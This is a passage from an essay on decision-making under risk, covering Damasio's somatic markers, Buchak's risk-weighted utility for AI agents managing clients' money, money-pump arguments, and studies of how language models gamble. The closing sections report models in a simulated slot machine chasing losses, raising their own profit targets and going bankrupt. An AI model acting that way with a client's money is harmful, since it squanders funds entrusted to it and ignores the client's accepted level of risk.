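Damasio's explanation, the somatic-marker hypothesis, is that experience links kinds of outcome with bodily feelings such as a tight stomach. When someone later considers an option that could lead to such an outcome, the feeling, or the brain's record of it, comes back and marks the option as good or bad. The person can then drop the bad options and think about the few that remain. Damasio described a patient who spent nearly half an hour weighing two dates for an appointment, then accepted at once when Damasio picked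 one. (The same patient had just driven calmly over a patch of ice where another driver had panicked and skidded, so the lack of feeling also had its uses.)

The main evidence comes from the Iowa gambling task, which Antoine Bechara, Damasio and their colleagues introduced in 1994. Players draw cards from four decks without knowing what is in them. In the original version, each card from decks A and B pays $100, but penalties total $1,250 for every ten cards, a net loss of $250. Each card from C and D pays only $50, but penalties total $250 for every ten cards, a net gain of $250. Healthy players gradually moved to the winning decks, while the patients kept returning to the losing ones. Unlike the patients, healthy players also began to sweat slightly before reaching for a losing deck, in some cases before they could say what was wrong with it.

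Later experiments weakened this interpretation. In 2004, Tiago Maia and James McClelland asked players more detailed questions and found that those who chose well usually knew which decks were better, so the feeling may not have come before the knowledge. Other researchers changed the payoffs so that the good decks had the larger wins and losses. Players then sweated more before choosing a good deck, which suggests that the sweating reflected the size of the stakes. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah pointed out that the bad decks pay well for the first few cards, so players have to overcome a good first impression. When Fellows and Farah reordered the cards so that the losses came early, patients with ventromedial damage did about as well as healthy people, so their difficulty with the original order may have been in changing their initial preference.

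Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, gave a version of the task with new wording and payoffs to 120 people and five language models. All five models did better than the people, and four came close to two simple algorithms. One of these algorithms usually picks the deck with the best average so far and occasionally tries another at random. It is a few lines of arithmetic and has no feelings, though people may disagree about whether a language model does. To learn which decks are bad, an agent needs a record of each option's past results, but that record doesn't have to be a feeling.

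However, choosing among four decks is a poor test of Damasio's broader idea that feelings cut an enormous number of options down to a few. Any agent that can't consider every option needs some way to do this. Wang and Hammer group emotion with attention and forgetting as functions that evolved in people to allocate limited mental resources. A machine will need priorities, and probably some kind of alarm that interrupts its other work. Whether to call these emotions is partly a question of definition. Anger after an insult made players of the guessing game reason worse, but a machine could have priorities and an alarm without this effect.

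### Taking risks for someone else

An agent that manages a client's money must take only risks the client will accept. Suppose a client has $10,000 to invest for a year. A bond will certainly earn $300. A fund is equally likely to gain $3,000 or lose $1,000, so it earns $1,000 on average. The client chooses the bond.

The philosopher Lara Buchak has a theory on which this choice can be rational even if each extra dollar is worth the same to the client. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, explain the formula. For a gamble with two outcomes, it is:

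value = worst + r(p) × (best − worst)

Here p is the probability of the better outcome, and r(p) is the weight the person gives to the chance of improving on the worst one. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. Buchak's standard example of a cautious person has r(p) = p², which gives an even chance a weight of only 0.25. To such a client, the fund is worth −1,000 + 0.25 × 4,000 = 0, so the bond is better.

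A client who maximises expected utility could make the same choice for another reason. If losing $1,000 would mean missing the rent, it might hurt as much as losing $3,000 normally would, and the fund would again be worth nothing on average. An adviser would want to know which explanation is true, because a small emergency reserve would solve this second client's problem but would not change the first client's caution.

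Suppose the first client faces the same choice every year for 20 years, always investing $10,000 and setting the gains and losses aside. Choosing the bond every year earns $6,000 in total, while choosing the fund earns $20,000 on average. If the years are independent, the fund has about a 6% chance of doing worse than the bonds and a 0.6% chance of losing money overall. For a gamble with many outcomes, Buchak's formula starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds the increase to each successively better one, multiplied by r(p), where p is the chance of doing at least that well. With r(p) = p², the 20 years in the fund are worth about $15,000 to the client. With the same attitude to risk, the client therefore prefers the bond when judging each year separately but the fund when judging all 20 years together.

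Clatterbuck and colleagues describe this kind of conflict between someone's caution about each investment and their caution about retirement. Adopting the client's attitude doesn't resolve the conflict, because the agent still has to decide which time span to apply that attitude to. The agent may do best to show the client the 20-year figures and ask again.

One reason for an agent to adopt its client's attitude to risk is that people may care about the risk itself. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine an adviser who stakes a cautious client's retirement savings on a reckless bet and wins. A client who cares only about money has lost nothing, but one who values not having their savings gambled with has lost something whatever the result. Overriding people's caution for their own good is also paternalistic. And an agent that sends emails and makes commitments in someone's name would misrepresent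 them if it were much bolder than they are.

However, caution may be only a strategy for getting what one wants, and sometimes a poor one. Clatterbuck and colleagues reproduce an investment company's figures in which $10,000 invested from 1970 to 2014 would have grown to about $390,000 in a conservative portfolio and $892,000 in an aggressive one. But the aggressive portfolio's largest loss along the way was 44%, compared with 14% for the conservative one, so investors had to tolerate larger losses to earn more. Some attitudes to risk also endanger other people, so a self-driving car, for example, shouldn't speed just because its owner would.

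A person's attitude to risk is also hard to determine. Clatterbuck and colleagues report that different ways of measuring it give inconsistent results, and that people's hypothetical choices don't predict their real ones. An apparent attitude to risk may also be a mistake about the odds. When the attitude is unknown, Buchak recommends using the most cautious reasonable one. In the example, applying that rule one year at a time could cost a bolder client $14,000 on average over the 20 years.

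Clatterbuck and colleagues lean towards having developers offer a menu of agents, each with a fixed attitude to risk kept within reasonable limits, much as pension providers offer a few funds. That seems sensible for investments, but less so for an agent that speaks in someone's name. In either case, the agent can combine the client's weighting r with accurate probabilities. It would then be cautious for one client and bolder for another, without sharing either client's errors about the odds.

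### Money pumps

A client with r(p) = p² violates the expected utility axiom that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble should never reverse a preference between them. Some AI theorists have argued that no advanced agent would choose like this, because others could exploit it. In the standard illustration, called a money pump, an agent that prefers a banana to an apple, a carrot to a banana and an apple to a carrot will pay a penny for each swap and end up with its original apple and three fewer pennies. They argue that violating any of the axioms exposes an agent to a sure loss like this, that developers and competition will eliminate such agents, and that advanced agents will therefore behave like expected-utility maximisers.

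Bales finds a fault in every step of the argument. One axiom says that, given three gambles, some mix of the best and worst is exactly as good as the middle one. Nobody has found a money pump that exploits agents who violate it. Such an agent might pay a penny to avoid any risk of catastrophe, however small, but it gets some safety in return, so it isn't guaranteed a loss. Philosophers also disagree about the axiom that an agent must be able to rank any two options, although Bales suspects that the money pump against agents who violate this axiom works.

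Competition may not eliminate exploitable agents either. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol sit on a company board that decides by majority vote. Alice and Bob prefer plan X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. The board's preferences are then circular, even though each member's are consistent. Yet many companies in highly competitive markets make decisions by majority vote. A money pump does no harm unless someone knows the agent's preferences, wants to exploit them and can supply the trades, and a swindler can usually just lie instead. Perfect consistency also takes a lot of effort to achieve, and developers might do better to spend that effort on, say, the agent's understanding of the stock market.

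Even if the argument worked, its conclusion would predict very little without some knowledge of what the agent values, because any behaviour, human or not, fits some utility function. The fruit trader, for example, may value a banana most at noon, a carrot most at one o'clock and an apple most at two, in which case every swap was worth the penny it cost.

Bales accepts the weaker claim that the risk of exploitation will push advanced agents towards maximizing expected utility, most strongly in situations they meet often and where someone is likely to exploit them. This claim still allows an agent to be cautious on a client's behalf. But the failure of the money-pump argument is no reason to give an agent human biases, since an agent can depart from expected utility in countless ways that no person would.

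### How language models gamble

Current language models already depart from human decision making in several ways. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models and 360 people choices between gambles, and compared their choices with those of an agent that always picks the gamble with the higher average payoff. The models fell into two groups. Among the leading models, the choices of those trained to reason, such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, correlated with the agent's at 0.86 to 1. For conversational models, the correlations were below 0.5.

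The conversational models were not very human-like either. The closest match to people was Claude Haiku 4.5, with a correlation of only 0.42. The order of the options, and whether they were described as gains or losses, affected the conversational models much more than they affected people. These figures probably exaggerate the difference between people and the reasoning models, because they come from variations on just three pairs of gambles, which the researchers chose to resemble classic problems where people depart from maximizing expected payoff.

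Training seems to account for much of the split. When Ge and colleagues compared versions of the same open models, those trained for mathematical reasoning were consistently in the group that followed the average payoff. Bini, Cong and colleagues suggest in *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) that another part of training has the opposite effect. They tested models from 2023 and 2024 on classic psychology questions. On ten questions about beliefs, such as how to update on new evidence, larger and newer models gave more rational answers, and Gemini 1.5 Pro got all ten right. On six questions about preferences, larger and newer models gave more humanlike answers. Claude 3 Opus answered four of the six as most people do, while the older Claude 2 did so on one.

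In one preference question, people first receive $1,000 and choose between another $500 for certain and an even chance of another $1,000. Most take the $500. When they instead receive $2,000 and must either lose $500 or take an even chance of losing $1,000, most gamble. Both versions offer the same final amounts, so the switch violates expected utility theory. Bini and colleagues conjecture that models pick up such preferences from training on human ratings. If so, a company could give an agent human attitudes to risk without deciding to.

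Models can also be too bold in a way that people are not. In another of Li and colleagues' tasks, players saw ten red and blue boxes and bet on the colour of the one that hid a coin. With six boxes of one colour and four of the other, people bet about 25% of what they could, and they bet more as the odds improved. Two reasoning models, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, bet around 90% whatever the odds and earned the highest scores.

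That policy would be dangerous with savings. Suppose a player starts with $100 and repeatedly bets a fixed share of the running total at even money, with a 60% chance of winning each round. After a typical ten rounds, with six wins and four losses, betting 25% each time would leave about $121, while betting 90% would leave 47 cents. Betting 90% still gives the higher average, because rare runs of luck pay enormous amounts. A client who wanted to retire on the money might reasonably prefer the 25% bets.

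The clearest case of models gambling badly comes from a simulated slot machine. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) gave six models $100 each and let them play or stop. The machine paid three times the bet 30% of the time, so each bet lost 10% on average and the best policy was not to play. The models went bankrupt in 0% to 3% of games when every bet was $10, and in 5% to 72% when they could bet anything from $5 to $100.

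Lee and colleagues then tried to isolate the cause in Llama 3.1 8B, the model with the highest rate.

| Betting rule | Games ending in bankruptcy |
|---|---|
| Fixed bet of $70 | 2% |
| Model picks one bet of up to $70 and keeps it | 5% |
| Model picks a new bet of up to $70 each round | 85% |
| Model picks a new bet of up to its whole balance each round | 80% |

The danger came from being able to choose again after a loss, as it does for people who chase their losses. Part of the difference between fixed and freely chosen bets is that the model usually stopped at its first loss when the bet was fixed, but played about 16 rounds when it could choose. In a separate investment game, asking the models to set their own profit target raised the bankruptcy rate from about 19% to 36%, and in nearly half of those games they raised the target during play.

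The six models were small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the results may not hold for newer ones. But they show that a machine can develop a habit like loss-chasing without a body or a bad mood, and in this game the habit lost it money and brought no benefit. Telling the models to maximise expected value reduced the extra bankruptcies that came with free betting in every model that had them, while telling them to maximise their final balance did not.
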